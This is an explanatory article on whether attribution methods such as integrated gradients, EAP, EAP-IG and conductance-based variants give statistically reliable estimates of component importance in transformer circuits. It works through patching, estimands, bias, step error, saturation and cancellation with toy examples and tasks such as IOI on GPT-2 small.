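# Are Attribution Scores Such as Integrated Gradients and EAP-IG Statistically Reliable Estimates of Component Importance?

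## What does it mean for a model component to be important, and what is being estimated?

An attribution score expresses how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to a given behaviour. Such scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a trained network's behaviour to the computations that produce it. Common methods include integrated gradients, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a combination of the two, EAP-IG. A typical study picks one narrow language-model task, scores every part of the model on a set of example prompts, and presents the highest-scoring parts as the mechanism behind the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that researchers seldom attach error bars to these results. Yet each score comes from a finite sample of prompts, and EAP and EAP-IG also approximate the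 effect they are meant to measure. Judging how far off a score is requires a definition of the correct value, which much of the literature leaves implicit.

### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs all read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their output to it, so the input to each one is the sum of everything earlier ones have added. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each head or MLP to every later one that reads its output. Here, "component" means any head, MLP or edge, since all three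 can receive scores.

GPT-2 small, the model usually tested in this literature, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. It has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Most of these, 31,320, lead into attention heads, because each head has separate edges for its query, key and value inputs. Another 1,014 lead into MLP layers and 157 into the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every possible next token.

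A circuit is the subset of components that researchers select as responsible for a behaviour. Definitions vary in strictness. Hanna and colleagues require the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on the method used to find it. The best-known example is the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

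### Three test tasks

A task here is a set of prompt pairs and an output metric. In each pair, the clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs by a small change that removes or reverses the reason for the answer. Three tasks recur throughout the research on reliability, and are described below with the corruptions and metrics that Hanna and colleagues used.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Output metric |
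|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The second "John" becomes "Sally" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus probability of verbs that do not |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 1741 becomes 1701 | Probability of end years 42 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 41 |

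GPT-2 small is good at the first and last of these. On 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) reports a mean probability difference of 81.7% on 10,000 Greater-Than prompts, where 100% would mean that the model put all its probability on valid years. The tasks are deliberately simple, so a researcher can generate thousands of prompts from a few templates and know exactly which word in each prompt decides the answer.

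### Patching one head on one pair

Activation patching measures what a component does by swapping its output between two runs of the model. The example here uses the IOI pair in the table and head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues call it a Name Mover Head because it attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies that name to the output. The numbers below are invented.

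1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric. The logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.5.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, the one with "Sally", and store the output of head 9.9.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored one and let all later layers recompute as usual. The logit difference is now 2.7.

The exact patching effect is the patched metric minus the clean metric, here 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8. In the notation of Méloux and colleagues, with x for the clean prompt, x_corr for the corrupted one, M_e for the activation of component e and Y for the output metric:

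S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

S is negative when a component supports the behaviour, because corrupting it lowers the metric, and positive when the component works against the behaviour, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do on IOI. The procedure for an edge is the same, except that only the receiving component gets the swapped value. The effect is exact in the sense that it is measured by running the model. Measuring it for every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 65 million runs, according to Méloux and colleagues' formula, and gradient methods exist to avoid that much computation.

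Many studies and tools patch in the reverse direction, restoring one clean activation in a run on the corrupted prompt and measuring how much of the behaviour returns. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this method and rescales the logit difference so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery. The two directions often disagree about which components matter, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why. Suppose a later component responds only when both A and B carry the clean signal. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the S defined above detects both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, because the other still carries the corrupted signal. If either signal is enough, restoring detects both A and B, while corrupting detects neither because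 the other one still carries the clean signal.

Papers also use different sign conventions. Hanna and colleagues score an edge by the change in loss when they corrupt it, and their loss is minus the metric, so a helpful edge gets a positive score where S would be negative. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which introduced EAP as a method for finding circuits, takes the absolute value and so loses the sign. Méloux and colleagues say in a footnote that EAP and EAP-IG measure the effect of restoration, but the papers that introduced the two methods define both as measuring the effect of corruption. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check first whether they measure corruption or restoration, and which sign they use.

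Even a perfectly measured S can differ from what people ordinarily mean by importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little compensated for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of a lost contribution, so a patching experiment would detect only about 30% of it. Effects are also not additive. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP layer after the first, but it failed completely when they disabled all of them together. S is the effect of changing one component while the others keep working and compensating, so it should not be read as that component's share of the behaviour.

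### From one pair to a population

Nobody studies IOI to learn about Mary, John and one trip to the store. The claims in circuit papers concern the task in general, so the effect on one pair has to stand in for the effect on many. Méloux and colleagues make the step explicit. They posit a population D of prompt pairs and define the target quantity for component e as the average effect over that population:

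μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)], with the pairs (x, x_corr) drawn from D

Statisticians call such a target an estimand. Researchers cannot run the model on the whole population, so they draw n pairs, compute a score on each, and average the scores to estimate μ_e. A selection rule then turns the averaged scores into a circuit. Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit by greedy search, aiming for 1 to 2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance.

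For IOI, the population is quite concrete because Wang and colleagues' generator fills 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and anyone can use it to draw more prompts. The population is less clear for other tasks. Hanna and colleagues also test whether GPT-2 small can name the country a capital city belongs to, using 190 examples built from the world's countries and capitals. A fresh sample is hard to define for this task because few capitals are left to draw.

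The quantity being estimated also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Syed and colleagues define an edge's impact as the absolute change in the metric and average that over pairs. An edge that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0 and an average absolute effect of 1. Selecting edges by average effect would therefore discard this edge, while selecting by average absolute effect would probably keep it.

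### Two kinds of error, and a spread that is neither

Suppose the population contains four kinds of prompt pair in equal numbers, and corrupting some head changes the logit difference by −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 and −1.6 on them. The target quantity, the mean effect, is −1.0, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.45 around it. This between-prompt variability reflects how the model treats different prompts, so it would exist even if someone ran every pair in the population with exact patching. More data would make the estimate of it more precise but would not reduce the variability itself.

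A researcher who patches the head on 25 randomly drawn pairs will get an average near −1.0, but the exact value will depend on which pairs were drawn. Over many repetitions, these averages would have a standard deviation of 0.45/√25 = 0.09. With 100 pairs, it would be 0.045. The square of this standard deviation is the sampling variance, which shrinks as pairs are added.

Suppose the researcher switches to a fast method that returns three quarters of the exact effect on every pair. Its scores average −0.75 over the whole population. The gap of 0.25 from the exact average is the bias, the part of the error that remains however many pairs are used. With 100 pairs, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from −0.82 to −0.68. This interval is narrow but excludes the right answer, and 10,000 pairs would only tighten it around the wrong number. The expected squared error is the bias squared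 plus the sampling variance, here 0.0625 + 0.0011, so nearly all of it is bias. This bias would do a circuit little harm if every component had it, because shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when a method shrinks some components' scores and inflates others.

Both errors are distances from μ_e, which may itself be the wrong quantity to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by an overlapping group of authors, separates estimation error from three other failures. The explanation may fit the model badly even at its best, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. The last failure is easy to make with averages. For example, a head with an effect of −0.5 on every prompt has the same μ_e as a head with an effect of −1 on half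 the prompts and 0 on the rest. It is fair to say that either head matters for IOI, but only the first fits the claim that "this head does the same job on every IOI prompt".

### Why "the importance of head 9.9" is incomplete

μ_e is defined by a population, a way of corrupting prompts and an output metric. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated, so two researchers can get different numbers for the same head without either making an error.

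Small changes to the prompts can greatly change a model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small's mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Since the behaviour is so much weaker on these prompts, there is little reason to expect the heads' average effects to stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly treat any patching result as applying only to the prompt distribution used to obtain it.

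The corruption determines which information the experiment traces. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" removes the clue about who is giving the drink, leaving the model roughly undecided between "John" and "Mary". Replacing it with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is about twice as wide. Heimersheim and Nanda advise that changing all the names helps find every relevant component, while a narrower change shows which information a particular component carries.

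In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, whether head 9.9 counted as important depended on the corruption and the metric, even with the model and the clean sentences held fixed. They restored one head at a time on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they swapped the second "John" for the other name, head 9.9 was detected under all three metrics: logit difference, the probability of the right name, and KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with those of the clean run. When they instead added random (Gaussian) noise to the model's internal representation of that word, the head was detected only under logit difference. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause, it was detected every time.

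Sometimes the choice of metric alone determines whether a head counts as important. Head 11.10 works against the right answer, so restoring it should lower the probability of the right name. But after the swap that probability is already only 0.03 on average, so it can't fall much further. The head's effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 cut-off. Logit difference can keep falling below zero, and the head was detected with that metric.

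Papers that use the same task name sometimes make these choices differently. For subject-verb agreement (SVA), Hanna and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences of varied structure and measured a difference in probabilities. Méloux and colleagues generated simpler singular and plural noun pairs and measured a difference in logits. Both call the task SVA, but an edge has a different μ_e in each. A complete statement would be something like "corrupting head 9.9 changes the mean logit difference by a given amount on prompts from these 15 templates, where the corrupted prompts have a third name in place of the repeated one."

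### Checking the circuit as a whole

Attribution scores rate components one at a time, but the combined effect of several components is not simply the sum of their individual effects. A set of high-scoring components chosen as a circuit may therefore still fail to perform the task together. Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by leaving it intact, replacing all other activations with corrupted or average values, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

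Wang and colleagues report the gap between the full model's mean logit difference and the circuit's. It came to 0.46 out of 3.56, so their 26 heads achieve 87% of the model's performance. The Greater-Than circuit that Hanna and colleagues published in 2023 recovers 89.5%. To compare tasks whose metrics have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues rescaled the measure in their 2024 paper:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

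Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on corrupted prompts. If the circuit scores 3.1 and the full model scores 3.6 on clean prompts and 0.1 on corrupted ones, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.1)/(3.6 − 0.1), or about 0.86.

Méloux and colleagues instead use circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Circuit error and faithfulness can disagree. A circuit that always picks the right name by a thin margin has a circuit error near zero but poor faithfulness. A circuit whose margin is too large on some prompts and that fails on others can have an average faithfulness close to 1 and still give many wrong answers. Neither measure shows whether two circuits contain the same edges, so researchers measure that overlap with the Jaccard index.

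Faithfulness also depends on which edges an evaluation keeps as part of the circuit. Some evaluations keep only the selected edges. Others keep every outgoing edge of any head or MLP layer that has at least one selected outgoing edge, including edges that the selection rule rejected. In circuits from the Pythia family of language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method than with the first.

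## How do integrated gradients, EAP and EAP-IG compute their scores?

Gradient methods avoid most of the separate runs that exact patching needs. A gradient is the rate at which the output metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all activations. Multiplying a component's gradient by the change in its activation between the two prompts estimates its patching effect. The estimate would be exact if the metric changed linearly with the activation. In a neural network it usually doesn't, and the methods differ mainly in where they measure the gradient to compensate for this.

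A toy model with a single number as its input shows how the methods differ. Let x = 0 stand for the corrupted prompt and x = 1 for the clean one. A component computes y = x², and its branch (its route to the output) adds y² to the metric. On the clean prompt, y is 1, so the branch adds 1. Patching y to its corrupted value of 0 removes that 1, so the true effect is 1, counting what the component adds to the metric as positive. S, the patched metric minus the clean one, has the opposite sign and would be −1.

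### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients, described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to divide a model's prediction among the features of its input, such as pixels or words. The method compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of signal. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model).

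A score based only on the gradient at the input can miss a feature completely. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

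Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i of a model F:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

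The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point of the line, so it averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points. If the scores then don't add up to the difference in output, m is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a highly nonlinear translation network. In the toy model, the output is x⁴ and the exact attribution to x is 1. Their formula gives 1.44 with five steps and 1.10 with 20, and needs 41 to come within 5%.

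These scores can differ from patching effects even when they satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with both baselines at 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Patching would give each variable an effect of 1, since resetting either to 0 lowers the minimum to 0. Patching effects can therefore add up to more or less than the total change in output, which is what integrated gradients scores sum to.

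The straight line is also a choice, since any other path from baseline to input gives a complete set of scores too, often a different one. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables with identical roles and values. Their argument applies to paths through input space. The activations of components inside the network don't necessarily follow a straight line when the input does, which matters for EAP-IG.

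### EAP: one gradient for every edge

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), applied the gradient shortcut to activation patching. Write a for a component's activation on the clean prompt and a_corr for its activation on the corrupted one. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces the metric's true curve with the tangent line at one point:

Y(a_corr) ≈ Y(a) + (a_corr − a) · ∂Y/∂a

Subtracting Y(a) from both sides leaves the patching effect on the left, so S ≈ (a_corr − a) · ∂Y/∂a. A real activation is a long vector at each token position, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing the results.

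Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this formula to edges. It might seem to need a separate gradient for each edge, but Syed and colleagues show why it doesn't. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, nudging one of those outputs has the same effect as nudging the input itself. Every edge into a component v therefore shares the gradient at v's input. The procedure for one prompt pair is then short:

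1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge from u to v, multiply the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input.

EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges the model has. For 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, that is 3,000 passes, compared with about 65 million for exact patching. For scoring each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving over exact patching.

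The score can depend heavily on where the gradient is taken. In the toy model the gradient of y² is 2y, which is 2 on the clean prompt. Since y changes by 1 between the prompts, EAP gives a score of 2, twice the true effect. Nanda's original version estimates restoration, so it takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, where it is 0. The score is then also 0, and the method misses a component whose true effect is 1. Nanda presents the technique as a fast first search, whose hits a researcher can then verify by exact patching, and considers a missed component a worse error than a false alarm.

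Some metrics have a zero gradient for every component at once. KL divergence from the clean run, for example, is at its minimum of 0 on the unpatched clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would score every edge as 0. Syed and colleagues avoid this problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues test a simple fix called the clean-corrupted baseline, which averages the gradients on the two prompts and requires one more backward pass. In the toy model, the average of 2 and 0 is 1, which is correct, but only because the branch is quadratic. If the branch added y³ instead, the gradients would be 3 and 0, and the score would be 1.5 instead of 1.

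### EAP-IG: averaging over a path

EAP-IG averages the gradient over a path, as integrated gradients does, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The form that Hanna and colleagues propose, which Méloux and colleagues label EAP-IG (inputs), moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Words can't be mixed, so it mixes their embeddings. For the IOI pair, the method feeds in vectors part of the way from "Sally" to the second "John". With the metric in place of Hanna and colleagues' loss, the score of an edge is:

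score(u → v) = (a_u,corr − a_u) · (1/m) Σ g_v(k/m), summed over k = 1 to m

Here a_u is the output of component u on the clean prompt, and g_v(k/m) is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on a blend k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. The last blend is the clean prompt, so one prompt pair takes m + 1 forward passes and m backward passes. With m = 1, the method is the same as EAP. The blends also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero at intermediate points on the path.

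In the toy model, the gradient at a fraction α of the path is 2α², which averages ⅔ over the path. Since y changes by 1 in total, EAP-IG (inputs) gives a score of ⅔, which is a third too low. The error arises because the average weights equal changes in x equally, while y changes by only ¼ in the first half of the path and by ¾ in the second. The smaller gradients in the first half therefore get too much weight. Using more steps doesn't fix this because the integral itself is ⅔.

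Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They tested 2 to 50 steps on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task, in which the model continues sentences such as "The nurse said that". Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, while every setting from three steps up gave circuits of similarly high faithfulness. They suggest that clean and corrupted prompts may be closer together than a photograph and a black image, and that selecting a good circuit may not require an accurate integral. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measured only the faithfulness of the finished circuits. It supports using five steps to find faithful circuits, but doesn't show that five steps give the same scores as 50.

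The other form, EAP-IG (activations), moves the activations themselves. Hanna and colleagues describe a version by Samuel Marks and colleagues that keeps the clean prompt as input, overwrites a component's output with blends of its corrupted and clean values, and averages the gradients. In the toy model, y now moves evenly from 0 to 1, so the gradient 2y averages 1 and the score is exactly right. This holds whenever only one activation moves and everything before it stays fixed, because the integral of the gradient is then the metric at one end minus the metric at the other, which is the exact patching effect.

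The drawback is that this method needs more compute. Overwriting an early component changes the inputs of later ones, so the method has to work through the layers in order and can only overwrite components together in groups that run in parallel. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings, 12 blocks of attention heads and 12 MLPs would make 25 such groups. Five steps would then take 125 forward and backward passes per pair, compared with about five for the inputs form.

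Moving a whole group together also reintroduces some error. Suppose two heads in the same layer have activations a and b that both go from 0 to 1, and the metric contains their product, ab. Corrupting either head alone changes the product from 1 to 0, so each head has an effect of 1. When both move together, the gradient for a is b, which averages ½ over the path, so each head scores ½. The activations form is exact for components whose contributions add up, but not for components that depend on each other. Joe Miller and colleagues built a version that needs less compute because it blends all the activations in one pass, but the blends then also affect one another across layers.

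### Conductance and the order of branches

An underestimate of one third affects which components a circuit keeps if it changes their ranking. For example, suppose the toy model has a second branch that copies x and contributes 0.9x to the metric. Its true effect is 0.9, compared with 1 for the first branch, and every method scores it correctly because it is linear. EAP-IG (inputs) scores the first branch at 0.67 and therefore ranks it below the second, so a circuit limited to one branch would keep the less important one. EAP with the gradient at the clean prompt scores the first branch at 2, which is further from its true effect but ranks the two branches correctly.

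A quantity called conductance corrects the weights. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced it to measure how much of the attribution to the inputs passes through a given neuron. For a neuron y in a hidden layer:

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂x_i dα

This sum over all input features was awkward to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Along the straight path, x_i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. Multiplying that rate by ∂y/∂x_i and summing over i gives, by the chain rule, the rate at which y itself moves:

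Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

Conductance is therefore integrated gradients along the path the hidden activation actually takes. In the toy model, the gradient is 2α² and y moves at the rate 2α. Their product, 4α³, integrates to 1, which is the true effect. The simpler form takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients. But Shrikumar and colleagues found that, on a small digit classifier, it predicted the effect of disabling neurons no better than a single gradient times the change in activation.

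Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, bring conductance to circuit discovery as conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. They divide the path between the prompts into K equal segments. Let a⁰ be an activation on the corrupted prompt, aᴷ its value on the clean one, and gᵏ the gradient of the metric with respect to it at point k. Summing over k = 0 to K − 1, the two scores are:

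EAP-IG (inputs): Σ gᵏ · (aᴷ − a⁰)/K

CEAP: Σ gᵏ · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

EAP-IG assumes that the activation changes by the same amount in every segment, whereas CEAP multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change in that segment. The forward passes already produce these intermediate activations, so CEAP needs no more model runs than EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

Wu and colleagues state the advantage as a theorem about what they call additive order preservation. Suppose the metric is a sum of branches, each depending on its own activation. A scoring method preserves their order if one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the metric more. According to the theorem, conductance always preserves this order, while integrated gradients doesn't always do so.

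When the output is a sum of branches, the gradient with respect to one branch's activation depends only on that branch. Integrating this gradient along the activation's path gives the branch's final value minus its starting value, whatever route the activation takes. Conductance therefore equals each branch's patching effect, so it gets both the sizes and the order right.

For integrated gradients a single counterexample is enough, and the toy model with its two branches is one. In Wu and colleagues' own example the error goes the other way, and integrated gradients overrates a branch. The input x goes from 0 to 3, and the first branch's activation rises by ⅓, then 1, then ⅓ over the three unit intervals. The metric follows it one for one in the outer intervals and ignores it in the middle one, so the true effect is ⅔. Integrated gradients averages the gradients 1, 0 and 1 to get ⅔, then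 multiplies by the total rise of 5⁄3, which gives 10⁄9. The second branch has both a true effect and a score of 1, so the order is reversed. (The paper prints the scores as 10⁄3 and 3 because it drops a factor of ⅓ from both, but their order is the same.)

The flaw shown by the theorem affects the inputs form of EAP-IG. By the same reasoning as for conductance, the activations form gives each additive branch its exact effect, scoring the toy model's branches at 1 and 0.9. CEAP's practical advantage over the activations form is that CEAP needs only one sweep along the path instead of one for each group of components.

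How much the theorem matters for a real transformer depends on how close its branches are to additive. Wu and colleagues point out that the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, but later heads and MLPs transform that sum nonlinearly, and components can depend on each other. If a metric contains the product ab and both activations rise evenly with x, conductance and both forms of EAP-IG give each activation a score of ½, although corrupting either one has an effect of 1. For these cases, Wu and colleagues argue that the additive case is still informative because the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is a sum of branches. That is reasonable for small changes in activation, but it relies on the same linear approximation that made EAP inaccurate. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits are at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts are redrawn, but not consistently more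 faithful.

### Step error and random error

All the path methods approximate an integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and the resulting step error can be as large as the differences between the methods. The error also depends on which end of each segment is used to compute the gradient. Hanna and colleagues' formula uses the end nearer the clean prompt, while Wu and colleagues' formulas use the end nearer the corrupted prompt. The table gives the y² branch's score under both conventions, with the corrupted-end score first. The branch's true effect is 1, and the competing branch scores 0.9.

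| Steps | EAP-IG (inputs) | EAP-IG (activations) | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.480 / 0.880 | 0.800 / 1.200 | 0.736 / 1.264 |
| 20 | 0.618 / 0.718 | 0.950 / 1.050 | 0.933 / 1.067 |
| 200 | 0.662 / 0.672 | 0.995 / 1.005 | 0.993 / 1.007 |
| Exact integral | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

With five steps and gradients from the corrupted end, all three methods score the y² branch below 0.9 and rank the two branches wrongly. The order-preservation theorem applies to the exact integral, and CEAP's sum needs 14 steps in this example to rank the branches correctly. Wu and colleagues use 200 steps for both CEAP and EAP-IG in their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. That many steps makes the error small in the toy model but requires 40 times as many gradients as the five steps Hanna and colleagues use.

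For EAP-IG (inputs), more steps can move the score further from the patching effect. With gradients from the clean end, the score is 0.88 at five steps and falls towards 0.67 as steps are added. The error from using few steps happens to offset part of the error from the uneven movement of y. If the scores settle as m grows, the sum is close to its integral, but the integral may still differ from the patching effect.

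Completeness can be used to detect step error in conductance, since the conductances of a whole layer must add up to the total change in the metric, as they do in the toy model (1 + 0.9 = 1.9). The scores from EAP-IG (inputs) need not match that total. In the toy model their sum approaches 1.57 as steps are added, so a sum below 1.9 doesn't show that m is too small. A better test for that method is to double m and see whether the scores or their ranking change.

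Step error is part of the bias rather than random error, because rerunning EAP-IG with the same prompts, model and number of steps gives the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Random numerical error appears only when a method chooses its baselines or path points at random. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, chooses both at random, averaging over baselines drawn from a dataset and positions between each baseline and the input. If EAP-IG (inputs) used random positions in the toy model, its score would still average ⅔, but a single run would typically miss that value by about 0.27 with five positions and about 0.04 with 200. Repeating the calculation with new random draws would reveal this error. Ordinary EAP-IG uses fixed positions, so repeating it would only give the same score again.

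Méloux and colleagues write that EAP and its successors introduce "estimation noise". The score for a fixed prompt pair doesn't change from run to run, so this noise must be approximation error that differs between pairs. Such differences can make EAP's scores more spread out than the exact effects they estimate. The sampling variance of an averaged EAP or EAP-IG score therefore comes entirely from which prompt pairs the researcher drew. If the corruption adds random noise to the embeddings, each draw of the noise is part of drawing the pair.

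## How closely do the scores match the effects they approximate?

Researchers can measure the bias of attribution scores on a small model by running exact patching on every component and comparing the results with the scores. They can also train models with known circuits and check whether a method finds the right edges. In both tests, EAP-IG finds many of the important edges, but it gets effect sizes wrong and misses some edges that the behaviour depends on.

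### Saturation

Attention heads are a common source of error. A head gives each earlier word a raw value, then uses a softmax to turn these values into weights that add up to 1. When one raw value is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and small changes to the raw values barely affect it. This problem, called saturation, makes the gradient almost zero even though a large change could move the head's attention to another word.

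In an invented example, an attention head divides its attention between two words. On the clean prompt, the first word's raw value is 6 higher than the second's, so its weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt, it is 2 lower, so the weight is 0.119. If the output metric rises one for one with this weight, patching lowers the metric by 0.878. EAP multiplies the clean gradient of 0.0025 by the change of 8, which gives a predicted drop of 0.020, about 2% of the true effect. Using the average gradient over five points along the path gives a predicted drop of 0.779, provided the raw value changes evenly along that path.

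In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found signs of this problem in Pythia-12B. They compared the rankings from Nanda's attribution patching and exact patching. Many queries and keys (the two vectors from which a head computes its raw attention values) had large effects but low scores. These were often the queries and keys that changed the attention weights most when patched.

Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after swapping in the corrupted query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the invented example it gives the correct drop of 0.878.

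*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Adding the second term of the Taylor expansion to EAP would completely fix the y² branch of the earlier toy model. It helps much less with saturation, because the curve's slope and second derivative are both close to zero at the clean prompt. For the invented head, the second-order Taylor estimate is a drop of 0.098, only 11% of the true effect.

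Other methods change the path or the gradient. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path of EAP-IG with one that adapts to the difference between the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs, to avoid flat regions. RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit for an output back through a network. For an MLP's activation function, the rule can use the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope, so a flat slope doesn't force the score to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that RelP can replace the gradient in both EAP and EAP-IG.

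### Cancellation

A component can affect the output both directly and through later components. If these effects have opposite signs, a small relative error in one can become a large relative error in the total. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

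Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It computes the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages their absolute values. When the blocked layer carries part of the indirect effect, the indirect effect no longer fully cancels the direct effect, so the component no longer gets a score near zero. Of the three neurons whose rank improved most clearly, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation.

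GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer and changes what the score measures. A component whose direct and indirect effects cancel has an exact patching effect of zero, but GradDrop can still give it a high score. Kramár and colleagues accept these false positives, as Nanda does, because exact patching can remove them afterwards. They also found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. For attention components, saturation was a bigger problem than cancellation, and the query and key correction brought most of the improvement.

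Even without these corrections, attribution patching needed less compute to find the most important components than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tested. However, they made most of their comparisons on a single prompt pair because exact patching took so much compute. Their IOI dataset had 120 pairs, built from six names.

### Self-repair

Exact patching effects include any compensation by other components, such as the backup heads in IOI, so a perfect approximation would include it too. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this compensation the Hydra effect.

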